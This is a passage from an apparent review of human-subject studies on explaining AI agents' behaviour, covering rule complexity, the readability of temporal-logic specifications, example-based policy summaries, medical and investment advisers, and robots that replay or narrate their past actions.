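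| One more appearance of each condition | 1.9 and 0.9 (not significant) | Not significant |
| Asking "what if" instead of asking for a prediction | Between 9 and 21 | Lower in all six experiments |

New concepts slowed readers the most. Adding one concept took them about as much extra time as adding five or six rules, although these figures come from separate experiments. Repeating a condition added very little time, which matters because many rule generators try to avoid overlap between rules. Lage and colleagues suggest that designers should pay more attention to length and to how they introduce new concepts.

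Separate definitions made people slower, which is surprising because programmers and lawyers use definitions to make long texts manageable. But in these experiments, each definition appeared in only two rules, and every question was about a different alien, so nobody could get used to a concept. Someone who works beside the inspection robot would look up "priority part" once and then know it. Lage and colleagues cite earlier research in which people sometimes worked faster with intermediate concepts they could recognise. The slowdown may therefore come mostly from learning a definition and looking back at it, and could disappear with practice.

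### When slower reading becomes a wrong answer

Longer and more complicated rules slowed people down but did not clearly make them less accurate. There are two reasons to be careful with this result.

First, the participants were a selected group. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of 367, excluding the rest mainly for failing the practice questions. Many of those excluded were probably rushing to collect their payment, but some may have found the rules too hard. The accuracy results therefore apply to people who had already shown they could follow simple rules of this kind.

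The participants also had as much time as they wanted. Lage and colleagues told them to put accuracy first and speed second, and think this made the effects of complexity show up more in reading time than in accuracy. In pilot studies, accuracy was much lower when people had to answer quickly. Twenty extra seconds make little difference to a customer comparing trading agents at home, but a worker who needs to know whether a robot arm is about to move can't use a rule that takes that long to work through.

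*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) reports an earlier round of these experiments, with 600 recruits. In both settings, accuracy fell as explanations got longer, a statistically significant effect. Oddly, accuracy rose when there were more new concepts. Both effects were very small, and neither appeared in 2019, so they are weak evidence that either kind of detail changes how often people are right.

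The type of question did reliably affect how often people answered correctly. In the experiments on length, the odds of a right answer to a "what if" question were about a fifth to a quarter of the odds for a prediction. Guessing can't explain this, because "what if" questions had only two possible answers and so were easier to guess. Lage and colleagues think people had to work out the original answer first and then check whether the change affected it.

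Such questions are common in real life. Someone who reads the cup robot's rules mostly wants to know what will change if the cup is full, or if the battery runs low halfway across the room. An experiment that only tests whether people can apply the rules to the case in front of them will overstate how usable the rules are.

In the pilot studies, Lage and colleagues found that rules were easier to follow as a list than as paragraphs. They also coloured the conditions blue and the results orange because this helped people find the relevant line. This fits the driving study, where a format that showed readers where to look did better than sentences.

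### Rules that permit many runs

A driving tree gives one action for each situation. Other rules only set limits, such as "always keep two metres from people", and leave the agent free to do anything within them. Engineers often write such limits in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds numbers and time intervals to this notation. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) makes the usual argument for STL, which is that it is flexible and easy to turn into ordinary language, so it can suit models that people need to interpret.

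Suppose a robot starts at column 1, row 1 of a grid. It wins if it reaches column 5, row 5 within 30 steps, and it loses if it comes within one square of an opponent who stands still at column 3, row 3. Somebody proposes this (invented) rule for it:

F₍₀,₃₀₎(*x* = 5 ∧ *y* = 5) ∧ G₍₀,₃₀₎ ¬(*x* = 3 ∧ *y* = 3)

F means "at some time" and G means "at all times", both between time 0 and time 30. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". In words, the robot must be at column 5, row 5 at some time, and must never be at column 3, row 3.

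This rule doesn't guarantee a win, although it sounds safe. The robot could obey it and win by going along the bottom row to column 5 and then straight up. But the rule also allows the robot to pass through column 3, row 2, in which case the opponent catches it. To notice this, the reader has to look for a run that obeys the rule and still loses.

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people tasks of this sort, based on a game of capture the flag. Participants saw a starting position and a rule, and had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win, whether some could lose, or whether no plan could obey it. Each person judged 30 rules. The rules appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees.

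On average, participants answered correctly 45 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Choosing at random among the three answers would give 33 percent. But half of the rules were valid, so someone who approved every rule without reading it would have scored about 50 percent, more than the average participant.

Participants leaned towards approval. They were right significantly more often than wrong when a rule was valid, but wrong significantly more often than right when it allowed the robot to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This error is especially serious for someone checking a safety rule, because it's most common when the rule is dangerous.

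Putting the rules into English did not significantly improve accuracy, and neither did drawing them as trees, although people preferred the text. So the symbols weren't the main problem. The tree clearly helped in the driving study, but the task there was different. The reader only had to follow the branch that matched the driver's situation. Someone judging every permitted run has to consider all the branches, so a layout that leads to a single branch is less useful.

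The complexity of the rules had no significant effect on accuracy either. The rules were 17 to 49 symbols long, which Siu and colleagues point out is short compared with what all but the simplest mobile robots would need. Errors tended to increase slightly with complexity, and a wider range of complexity might have produced a clear effect.

Few researchers had checked whether people could read such rules. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic made a system interpretable or something similar, and none had tested the claim on anyone but the authors.

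### One run or all runs

People without training can do quite well with temporal logic if the question is easier. In Amitai and colleagues' system for finding clips, the queries are temporal-logic formulas, but users see only menus. Untrained participants correctly matched most of these queries to clips.

The menus came out of several failed designs. In the first pilot studies, people could write whatever they liked, and they made requests such as "The Frog can hop away from vehicles", which was too vague for a program to search for. Next, Amitai and colleagues taught people a written template with a start, an end and forbidden actions. This worked better, and menus then removed the typing errors. People seem to handle a few fixed patterns much better than a language in which they can say anything.

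But to match a query to a clip, a participant only has to watch one run and check whether the car does what the query describes. Siu and colleagues asked about every run that a rule permits, of which there may be thousands. They also reanalysed data from an earlier study in which students and researchers trained in temporal logic judged whether single sequences fitted a formula. Those people were right more often than the capture-the-flag participants, though they had only two answers to choose from. Like the capture-the-flag participants, they found it harder to recognise a mismatch than a match.

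People can get even a question about one run wrong if ordinary language suggests something the logic doesn't require. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic (LTL)* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) uses the formula "eventually red and eventually green" as a quiz question about coloured lights. A sequence with red at the second moment and green at the fifth satisfies it. The formula doesn't require the lights to be on together or to come on in a particular order, but it's easy to read either condition into the sentence.

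### Making readers work through examples

If people approve a rule after imagining one good run, it might help to have them produce more runs. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this in a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, using a simpler grid game like the one above. Most of the 55 adults they recruited judged ten rules each as valid or invalid. The rules used the words "always" and "eventually" instead of symbols.

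The control group judged whether a rule was valid without drawing anything. The other two groups first had to draw paths for the robot that obeyed the rule. They needed three winning paths to call the rule valid, or one losing path to call it invalid. In one of these groups, a program checked every path and rejected any that broke the rule. The other group got no feedback on whether their paths were allowed.

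| Group | Correct judgements | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The extra work roughly doubled the time taken and did not significantly improve accuracy. All three groups did better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, but they were still wrong a third of the time, which makes this a weak safety check. Scores were higher than in the 2023 study, but this doesn't show progress, because that study had three possible answers instead of two.

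The paths people drew help explain why the exercise failed. In the group without feedback, 34 percent of the paths broke the rule they were supposed to obey. When a rule was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it. They understood the rule well enough to find good runs, and were convinced by them that the rule was valid. Some people correctly rejected a rule for the wrong reason, because they had drawn a losing path that the rule didn't allow.

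A better approach is to try to make the robot lose. One participant wrote, "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." Hurley and colleagues propose training people to look for such cases, and wonder whether lawyers or compliance officers, whose work involves looking for them, would do better than logicians. Their instructions asked anyone who wanted to approve a rule to give three winning paths, which may have encouraged the habit they wanted to break. Asking for three serious attempts to lose would test the idea better.

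The bias towards approval did not clearly return in this study. Accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid rules. The drawing groups needed three paths to approve a rule but only one to reject it, which may have offset the bias, though this can't explain the control group's result. With so few participants, the study could also have missed a moderate bias.

There is little evidence that particular words caused the errors. Only 32 percent of participants were right about one rule that contained "not", but scores were typical for other rules with "not" that were no longer and no more deeply nested. Four people mentioned trouble with conditions inside other conditions, but neither the number of symbols nor the depth of nesting predicted whether people answered correctly.

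Feedback did make the work more bearable. Of the fourteen participants who said they were confused or frustrated, only one was in the group with feedback. The researchers classed one member of that group as having given up, compared with three in the other drawing group and four in the control group. This is a benefit because people can't use a rule they have stopped reading. But the study lasted a single session, and the researchers note that much of the evidence for learning by doing comes from courses that last months.

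### Experts and checking tools

Like saliency maps, formal rules may suit the people who debug agents better than the people who use them. Patients don't read a pacemaker's technical file, but they benefit because engineers and regulators do. On this view, tests on the general public are irrelevant.

Expertise helps only a little. In the 2023 study, people who said they were more familiar with formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems) were somewhat more accurate, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 most familiar participants were also very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. An expert who is confident even when wrong may be more dangerous than a novice who asks for help. In the 2024 study, familiarity had no significant effect, but only seven participants rated theirs above the middle of the scale.

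Siu and colleagues also review earlier tests of people trained in Z, another specification language. Computer scientists sometimes applied everyday shortcuts instead of logic, especially when a rule referred to familiar things. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. In another study, students on a verification course were right 89 percent of the time about the meaning of symbols, 79 percent about logical implications and 63 percent about incomplete operations. As in Lage and colleagues' experiments, people found it easier to read a rule than to work out what follows from it.

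The better argument for experts is that they can analyse rules with software rather than rely on reading them. A program called a model checker can take a description of a system and a temporal-logic formula and search for a run that breaks the formula. If it finds none, it has proved that none exists in the system as described. For the grid example, an engineer could ask for a run that obeys the proposed rule and comes within one square of the opponent, and the program would find the path through column 3, row 2. Amitai and colleagues also describe a type of tool that fills in a blank. An engineer enters "it is always the case that ___ implies that the system fails in the next step", and the tool looks for a condition that makes the sentence true.

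No video or narrative allows this kind of check, which is a strong reason to produce exact rules even if the buyer of a robot never reads them.

But a checker can only test what someone specifies. The engineer in the example already knew that one square was too close. Hurley and colleagues chose a game because they could write down exactly what winning meant, whereas a car owner who wants her car to "watch out for nearby cyclists" has not said how near is too near. Someone still has to judge whether the formal specification matches what people want, and readers did badly at this. People who use checking tools make this judgement less often, but each judgement matters more.

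Recent work has made specifications easier to write but has paid less attention to whether people understand them. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), seven master's students who had spent six weeks learning Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, used an AI tool to write the conditions that the checker needs. They succeeded in 18 of the 21 tasks they did with the tool. The conditions had to pass tests prepared by the researchers, so the students could succeed without being able to spot a condition that was precise but wrong.

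*SpecSyn* (2026) asked 17 graduate students trained in formal specifications to rate specifications written by a language model. The students rated them about as highly as the reference specifications, both for helping them understand a program and for capturing what it was meant to do. These ratings are opinions, which may not match how much a description actually helps. In the driving study, people rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree, although the tree had helped them more.

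*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) addresses the problem of lay readers by using a language model to translate a requirement from ordinary language into a formula, then explain which part of the formula comes from which part of the requirement. The study also discusses a tool that draws formulas as timelines. Both could help a reader notice a missing condition. However, a fluent explanation could also make the reader more willing to approve a bad formula, and translation into English did not fix that problem in 2023.

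Another possibility, suggested by Hurley and colleagues, is for a program to search for a varied set of runs that only just obey a rule and show them to the person who has to approve it. She could judge those runs without having to imagine thousands of others or write down everything she cares about in advance. STL can measure how narrowly a run obeys a rule, as well as whether it does. If a speed must stay below 10, a run that peaks at 9.9 obeys the rule by 0.1. In the grid game, the path through column 3, row 2 obeys the rule by a single square, so it would be among the first she saw.

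## A treatment adviser with nothing to film

A few well-chosen cases can also show how an agent behaves when there is nothing to film. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and researchers have trained agents to recommend doses of both. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) calls sepsis a recurring benchmark for such agents, because treatment is a series of decisions with serious consequences and hospitals have large sets of records to learn from. The agent's world state is a row of numbers from a patient's record, such as blood pressure and test results.

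A film of this agent would show numbers changing on a screen. Amir and colleagues (2018) advised writing rules for virtual agents, but another option is a table of examples, where each row gives one patient's state and the action the agent chose. The table demonstrates behaviour as a video clip does, but it also lets the reader compare two patients side by side and see quantities that can't be filmed. Whoever makes the table can also invent a patient and record what the agent recommends.

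Each line of the table can be accurate, but unlike a rule, the table leaves the reader to work out what the agent would do with anyone not listed.

### Two patients near a threshold

Suppose an agent gives a drug when a blood marker is above 50 on a scale of 0 to 100. A reader who doesn't know the threshold sees the agent's decisions for ten patients. Those with markers of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 got no drug, and those with 75, 80, 85, 90 and 95 got it. As far as she can tell, the threshold could be anywhere between 25 and 75, so a guess of 50 could be off by up to 25 points.

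Another reader learns more from two patients than the first did from ten. She sees one at 48 who got no drug and one at 52 who did. She knows the threshold is between 48 and 52, so the same guess can be wrong by at most 2 points.

Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) give the general result in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*. To find a threshold to within a thousandth of the scale, a learner needs about 1,000 randomly chosen cases. If she can pick the cases herself, she needs about ten, because each one can halve the range in which the threshold could lie. A teacher who already knows the threshold needs only two cases to teach it to her, however precise the answer has to be.

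The teacher also has to know how the learner generalises from examples. The pair at 48 and 52 works only if the learner assumes that there is one threshold and that everyone above it gets the drug. If she suspects that the agent treats only patients between 50 and 60, the pair fits that too, and she needs to see a patient at 95. The two patients should also be alike in other ways. If the patient at 48 is eighty years old and the one at 52 is forty, she may conclude that the agent decides by age.

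Close calls may also be hard to learn from. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) cites experiments on judging line lengths and the outcomes of baseball games in which training on idealised cases worked better than training on noisy or hard ones. It might therefore help to show examples of patients at 10 and 90 before those at 48 and 52.

HIGHLIGHTS selects cases with large gaps between Q-values, so it would probably choose the wrong patients here. At the threshold, giving the drug and withholding it are about equally good, so the gap is close to zero. The gap is much larger at 95, where withholding the drug would be a serious mistake. The summary would show the patients for whom the decision matters most and leave the threshold unclear.

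A rule, "give the drug if the marker is above 50", states the threshold exactly. But suppose the agent also withholds the drug from anyone with kidney failure, and the rule omits this. Out of 1,000 patients, 500 have a marker above 50, and 20 of those have kidney failure. The rule is right about 980 patients, or 98 percent, but wrong about all 20 of the patients to whom the exception applies. A table could include one of them:

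| Marker | Kidney failure | Agent's action |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | No | No drug |
| 52 | No | Drug |
| 80 | Yes | No drug |

Without the last line, someone reading the table would probably make the same 20 mistakes as someone reading the rule. But she might notice that nobody in the table has kidney failure and wonder what happens to such patients. Someone reading the rule would have no reason to wonder, because it seems to cover everyone.

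### Matching cases or inferring a goal

In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) studied how the best choice of examples depends on which of two ways a reader generalises from them.

In imitation learning, the reader doesn't consider the agent's goal and expects it to do what it did in similar cases. In inverse reinforcement learning, she first infers the agent's goal from its actions, then works out which action would best serve it.

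Suppose an agent gives a drug whenever a marker is high and stops when it falls. If the next patient's marker is high, both methods predict that the agent will give the drug. But if the drug has stopped working, a reader who thinks the agent's goal is to keep the marker low might expect it to try another drug, even though no example shows this. To make that prediction, she has to know what the other drugs do.

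Both methods are plausible accounts of how people think. Lage and colleagues point out that some psychologists hold that people classify new things by their similarity to remembered ones, while other research suggests that people infer others' beliefs and desires from their actions.

Lage and colleagues chose examples for a reader who imitates by linking all the states in a network, with stronger links between more similar states. The actions in the example states spread along these links to predict the actions in the rest. Their program adds one example at a time, choosing whichever leaves the fewest wrong predictions. In the invented hospital, once the patients at 48 and 52 are in the table, nearly all the remaining mistakes concern kidney failure. The program would therefore tend to add a kidney patient next, if its measure of similarity gave enough weight to kidney failure.

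For a reader who infers goals, the useful examples are those that rule goals out. Suppose an agent on a board of coloured tiles can reach a blue tile or a green one equally quickly, and goes to the blue one. Blue must then be worth at least as much to it as green. In general, every action *a* that the agent takes in a state *s* implies this, for any other action *a′* that it could have taken:

*w* · (*μ*(*s*, *a*) − *μ*(*s*, *a′*)) ≥ 0

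*w* lists how much each colour is worth, and *μ*(*s*, *a*) lists how often the agent is expected to land on each colour if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy, with later visits counting for less. In the example, the formula reduces to *w*(blue) − *w*(green) ≥ 0. Showing the agent choose blue over green again would not add a new inequality, but showing it choose green over red would. The program looks for a small set of trajectories that together imply every inequality for the whole policy. If the summary has space left, the program adds random trajectories.

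### Summaries made for the wrong reader

Lage and colleagues first tested these methods on simulated readers in three domains. The first was a 9 × 9 grid of tiles in five colours, worth between −100 and 100 points each. The second was a tiny Pac-Man maze with one pellet and one ghost. The third was a simulator of HIV treatment, in which the agent sees six biomarkers and decides whether to give each of two drugs, so it has four possible actions.

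Each simulated reader got summaries made for its own way of generalising and for the other one. Predictions were usually best when the two matched. These are the accuracies for the summaries that Lage and colleagues later showed to people, measured on all the states that the summaries left out:

| Domain | Summary made for | Reader who imitates | Reader who infers goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | Imitation | 89% | 44% |
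| HIV treatment | Inferring goals | 76% | 91% |
| Coloured grid | Imitation | 63% | 20% |
| Coloured grid | Inferring goals | 24% | 91% |

With a mismatch, accuracy on the grid was close to the 20 percent expected from guessing among the five actions, so the summary was almost worthless. Pac-Man was a partial exception, because the reader who inferred goals did about as well with either summary.

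In the main simulations, where the HIV summaries were twice as long as those in the table, imitation with a matching summary gave more accurate predictions than inferring goals for HIV treatment and Pac-Man. Inferring goals was better on the grid, where an imitating reader knew the colours of a tile and its neighbours but not the way to a distant blue tile.

### Twelve patients as bar charts

Lage and colleagues then recruited 147 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. 72 worked on HIV treatment and 75 on the grid, and each group was split about evenly between the two kinds of summary. The HIV summaries showed twelve states, each as a bar chart of six blood tests with the agent's treatment written above. The imitation summary presented the twelve charts separately, and the other summary grouped them into four sequences of three. Each grid summary was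 a map marked with 24 of the agent's moves. Participants then predicted the agent's action in nine new states and described how they had decided.

In the HIV task, 78 percent described some form of imitation, such as looking for the most similar chart, and only one person described inferring a goal. Participants with the imitation summary were right 45 percent of the time, significantly more than the 33 percent for the others. Guessing would give 25 percent.

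On the grid, 27 percent of participants described inferring a goal, such as that the agent takes "the shortest path to the nearest blue square", and 15 percent described imitation. The other answers were too vague to classify. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of summary (38 and 37 percent). But the 20 people who described inferring a goal were right 66 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the 11 who described imitation.

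The advantage of the imitation summary in the HIV task may be smaller in practice, because the participants were tested on states where the choice of summary mattered more than usual. For a simulated reader who imitates, switching to the wrong summary lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on the nine test states, but by 13 points across all the unseen states. Even with the better summary, participants were wrong more than half the time, which is far too often for someone supervising a treatment agent.

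The study also provides little evidence of how doctors would generalise. Lage and colleagues disguised the names of the disease, the drugs and the biomarkers, so participants could hardly infer the agent's goal. One participant was "unsure what each bar represents (good or bad?)". A doctor would know which changes in a patient's blood are good and what each drug does to them, so she might infer the goal much more easily. Lage and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the domain affects which method people use.

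Lage and colleagues recommend involving the user in choosing examples, because people generalised differently even within one domain. Later research still models the reader. The *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) include a method that treats choosing examples as Bayesian inference, and they connect such methods to the human ability to reason about what other people believe.

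### Cases and rules for an insulin adviser

van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, compared examples directly with rules. They used an imaginary system that tells people with diabetes whether to take more or less insulin than usual, depending on things like exercise, sleep and alcohol. It explained one piece of advice at a time, so participants had to build up a picture of the whole policy themselves.

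One group got rules containing the system's thresholds. Another got pairs of past situations, one on each side of the threshold, like the patients at 48 and 52, though the pairs weren't necessarily that close. In one illustration, the temperatures are 7 and 31 degrees. A control group got no explanation.

In the first experiment, 45 people without diabetes saw 18 situations with the system's advice, then predicted its advice in 30 new ones. Those who saw rules were significantly better at naming the factor behind the advice, but neither rules nor examples significantly improved predictions. People who saw rules also felt that they understood the system better than the control group did, but this feeling did not correlate significantly with their results.

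The advice may have been too easy to guess, since even the control group named the right factor nearly 70 percent of the time. With only about 15 people per group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit.

The second experiment, with 45 other people, used a system that was wrong a third of the time. Both kinds of explanation made people follow its advice more often, including when it was wrong, and neither led to significantly more correct decisions. The effect was clear for examples (p < 0.001) but only just significant for rules (p = 0.049), in an analysis that left out one unusual participant.

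Other studies also suggest that examples are persuasive. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), participants agreed with an AI's diagnosis 76 percent of the time when it came with example cases and 63 percent when it came with the contribution of each feature. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, describe a 2023 stock-trading experiment in which a confident AI was sometimes wrong. People over-relied on it more often when they saw examples than when they saw rules. A past case where the advice worked is evidence for the advice, but people may overweight it because they don't see the cases where similar advice failed.

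In their own experiment, Cau and Spano got better results with cases that lie just across a threshold. They asked 288 people to decide on loan applications with an AI's help. Some saw counterfactual explanations, which describe how an application would have to change for the AI to reverse its decision. People found these harder to understand than other explanations but made more accurate decisions with them overall.

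### Intensive-care staff

The missing exception also worried doctors in one study. Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026), in *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, showed four intensive-care physicians a mock-up of a system that recommends ventilator settings. One screen explained a recommendation with an if-then rule that only approximated the system's reasoning. All four wanted to drop the rule, and one commented "False security." They feared that users would think the system was simpler than it is, and that inexperienced colleagues would learn medical rules that nobody had validated.

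Three of the four physicians rated the rule as easy to follow and the fourth gave no rating, so the danger came partly from the rule's clarity. The physicians liked a bar chart of the seven most important inputs, though one asked what consequences to draw from it. Four nurses also found the chart understandable but doubted that they would use it at work. These are the opinions of eight people about a mock-up, and the physicians had helped with earlier stages of the project.

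In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) had 25 physicians think aloud while they treated sepsis patients from real records. Several displays drew on the 100 most similar past patients. One showed how often doctors had given those patients each treatment, so the examples came from other doctors, not an agent.

Physicians often used these displays much as an imitating reader would. In four cases, they turned against their own plan after seeing that very few colleagues had chosen it. Some also reasoned about causes. One was surprised that stopping both fluids and vasopressors was associated with the best outcomes, and guessed that a sedative might be causing the patient's low blood pressure. That guess relied on medical knowledge, and the people who matched anonymous bar charts in the HIV study had no similar knowledge to use.

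The physicians also paid more attention to what was unusual about a patient than to what was typical. For one patient, a list of her unusual features led four of the five who saw it to look further into conflicting signs about her heart. A list of the features she shared with similar patients had no visible influence on anyone. So a table of examples for physicians should probably mark how each patient differs from the others.

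Typical patients may also make an agent look better than it is. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) evaluated a sepsis adviser on the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, its recommendations scored significantly better than the original doctors' decisions. That advantage disappeared for patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems, and doctors most want help with complex patients like these.

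In the same study, 228 critical-care physicians treated complex cases. Without AI advice, they chose one of the best treatments, as judged by a panel of experts, 47.1 percent of the time. The figure was 56.3 percent with a single recommendation, 47.9 percent with a list of two or three options to consider, and 42.9 percent with a list of options to avoid. Only the difference between the single recommendation and the options to avoid was significant.

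If the physicians had always followed the single recommendation, they would have been right only 31.8 percent of the time. They often improved on poor advice by choosing a slightly different dose. One physician who saw several options found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". A longer list gave the physicians more to reconcile, which is a reason to keep a table of examples short and to explain why two similar patients got different treatments.

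### Investors

For an investment adviser, a table of examples could list market conditions and trades. A customer who wants to know what her trading agent will do if the market falls 10 percent in a morning might see that it holds her shares after a 9 percent fall and sells half of them after an 11 percent fall. Recent experiments with investors have tested explanations of single recommendations rather than tables like this.

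In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 members of South Korean pension plans to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven products. Each participant then saw either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio recommended by an AI and could revise their choice. Half the participants also got a short paragraph explaining the recommendation. The recommendations came from GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which were leading models when the experiment ran in 2024.

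People followed the advice in part. Eighty-one percent changed their portfolios, and about 37 percent of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into their final choices. The explanation had no detectable effect on how closely they followed the advice. It came with a complete list of recommended percentages, so people may have felt they already had what they needed. They also couldn't tell from the explanation what the AI would recommend to someone else, or to them in a different market.

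Explanations of automated investment advice can also increase customers' trust without improving their understanding of the advice. *Agentic AI* (2026) cites research showing that this sometimes happened when firms, to meet European transparency rules, introduced explanations of which features had influenced a recommendation.

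## Physical robots that replay and narrate their actions

Amir and colleagues expected video to suit agents with bodies, and a kitchen robot is much easier to film than a treatment adviser. But video shows the movements that result from a robot's decisions, not how it made those decisions. Several research groups have tested how much people can work out from watching a robot, and what changes when it also displays its plan, acts out an earlier mistake or describes what it did.

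### Watching a robot search for people

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, used a small tracked robot called R5, which drives around a pen looking for people, as a rescue robot might after a building collapse. Its plan has six goals. One of them, "Detect Human", takes over from "Roam" when the heat sensor picks up what could be a person. The robot then moves about and flashes coloured lights to get the person to walk in front of it, because a moving person keeps setting off the sensor, but an onlooker can't see that this is why the lights are flashing.

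In one experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot. In another, 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the robot itself for at least three minutes. About half the people in each experiment also saw a live diagram of the plan, in which the active goals lit up. Everyone then answered questions in their own words, such as what the robot was doing and why its lights flashed. A researcher marked the answers without knowing who had seen the diagram.

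| | Robot alone | Robot and plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Video:** accuracy of answers (out of 6) | 1.86 | 3.39 |
| **Video:** said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% |
| **In the room:** accuracy of answers (out of 6) | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| **In the room:** said they understood the robot's objective | 50% | 89% |

People who only watched the robot got less than a third of the points, although most of those who saw the plain video thought they understood its objective. The diagram nearly doubled the scores in both experiments.

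Part of this gain probably came from the diagram's labels, which included the words "Detect Human" and so more or less stated what the robot was doing. Gyevnar and Towers's objection to explanations that contain the answer applies here, and the labels also made the diagram partly text. The result is still useful for someone who meets such a robot, since a couple of words helped people understand what it was doing when minutes of watching had not.

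Some participants misunderstood the robot despite the labels. Wortham and colleagues quote people with science or engineering degrees who thought it was mapping the room or "maybe finding certain colours". Although the diagram lit up "Sleep" whenever the robot stopped and its lights went out, only six of the 55 visitors could explain why it stopped.

Seeing the robot in person doesn't seem to have made people's understanding of it much more accurate than watching the video did. The two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable, because Wortham and colleagues counted the question about stopping only in the second experiment, and the museum visitors were a different group of people. The visitors reported more emotion, mostly curiosity. The diagram significantly increased the share of people who felt they understood the robot, but only among those who saw it in person.

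### The current plan as speech

A diagram doesn't help someone who can't see a screen. Wortham and Rogers, in *The Muttering Robot*, had a robot say aloud which behaviour it had selected. This significantly improved people's understanding, about as much as the visual display had. *Using Other Minds*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Bath, reports improvements from both the display and the speech in larger online samples from a range of countries. Rotsidis, Theodorou and Wortham moved the diagram to a phone app that uses augmented reality, which adds computer graphics to a view of the real world.

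If speech and a diagram work about equally well, people probably benefit mainly from learning the robot's current goal. Neither speech nor the diagram helps someone who arrives after the robot has finished and finds a part in the wrong box.

### Acting out a past mistake

Han and Yanco studied this situation in *Communicating Missing Causal Information to Explain a Robot's Past Behavior* (2023). A wheeled robot with one arm had been collecting gearbox parts. It had mistaken a torn piece of wood for a part and picked it up, made a detour around an obstacle on the floor, and put a part in the wrong section of a caddy, a tray with compartments. Han and Yanco showed 665 people videos in which the robot explained these events after the objects had gone, and asked them to infer where it had picked up the wood, why it had made the detour and where it had placed the part.

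The researchers tested three kinds of explanation, alone and in combination. The robot could repeat its movements, describe the event aloud, or project markers onto the table and floor. To explain the detour, it projected yellow dots where the obstacle had been and arrows along the path it had taken.

In *Mixed-Reality Robot Behavior Replay* (Han, Williams and Yanco, 2022), the robot's task is organised as a tree of separate behaviours, such as "pick up the part". While the robot carries out a behaviour, the software saves the commands sent to the arm, head and wheels, along with any projections and speech. To replay the behaviour, the software resends the same commands with the same timing, rather than having the robot look at the scene and decide again.

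The best explanation depended on what people had to infer:

- **Picking:** Projection or speech gave more people a quick answer, but more people also said they couldn't get the answer from them. Physical replay was slow but led to accurate answers. Only half of the participants were right with projection alone, according to Ngo, Carter and Steinfeld (2024), in *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation During a Pick-and-Place Task*.
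- **Navigation:** With projection alone, 60 percent worked out the reason for the detour.
- **Placing:** Speech alone let people quickly identify the section of the caddy.

These differences make sense, because a patch of light on an empty table doesn't show that an arm once reached for something there, whereas arrows curving around a marked obstacle need almost no explanation. A few words are enough to name one section of a caddy.

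Han and Yanco recommend combining all three, which gave the best results overall. The combination also contained the most information, so its results don't show that any one form is better. In *Robot Explanations*, a dissertation that includes this research, Han (2021) reports less mental workload and greater trust with the combination, but according to the 2022 summary, the findings on both are inconclusive.

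The picking results are the best support here for showing what a physical agent does, because the arm's movement gave people information they had trouble getting from words or lights. The movement still worked best when words and lights were added.

### What a replay leaves out

In the replay, the gripper closes on nothing. The viewer can't see the piece of wood, so she can't judge whether it looked like a gearbox part or whether the robot made a mistake that no person would make. The projection only marks where the robot perceived the object to be.

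The robot may also fail to detect that something went wrong. If its log records the piece of wood as a gearbox part, a sentence generated from the log will repeat the error. Someone has to notice the mistake before the robot can explain it. Ngo and colleagues had a similar problem with a robot that reached for a block that wasn't there. It said aloud that its camera wasn't working, but the researchers had written that explanation. A robot that could diagnose the fault itself might not have reached for the block.

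A replay can also reproduce the robot's own movements inaccurately. Han and colleagues found that the replayed detour ended a few centimetres from the original destination. If the robot then replays how it placed the part, its gripper may be above a different section of the caddy, when the viewer is trying to find out which section it used. The researchers suggest recording intermediate positions for the robot to drive to, as they already did for the arm.

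Like a video clip, a replay shows only one run, so the viewer still has to guess what the robot would do if the obstacle were a child. A replay can also cause a collision if the robot repeats old commands without checking what is in the room now.

### One route told in two ways

Speech doesn't require the robot to go back to where something happened, and it can be as short as the listener wants. Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016), in *Verbalization*, made the level of detail adjustable for a robot that escorts visitors and carries objects between offices in three connected buildings. The listener's preferences have three parts:

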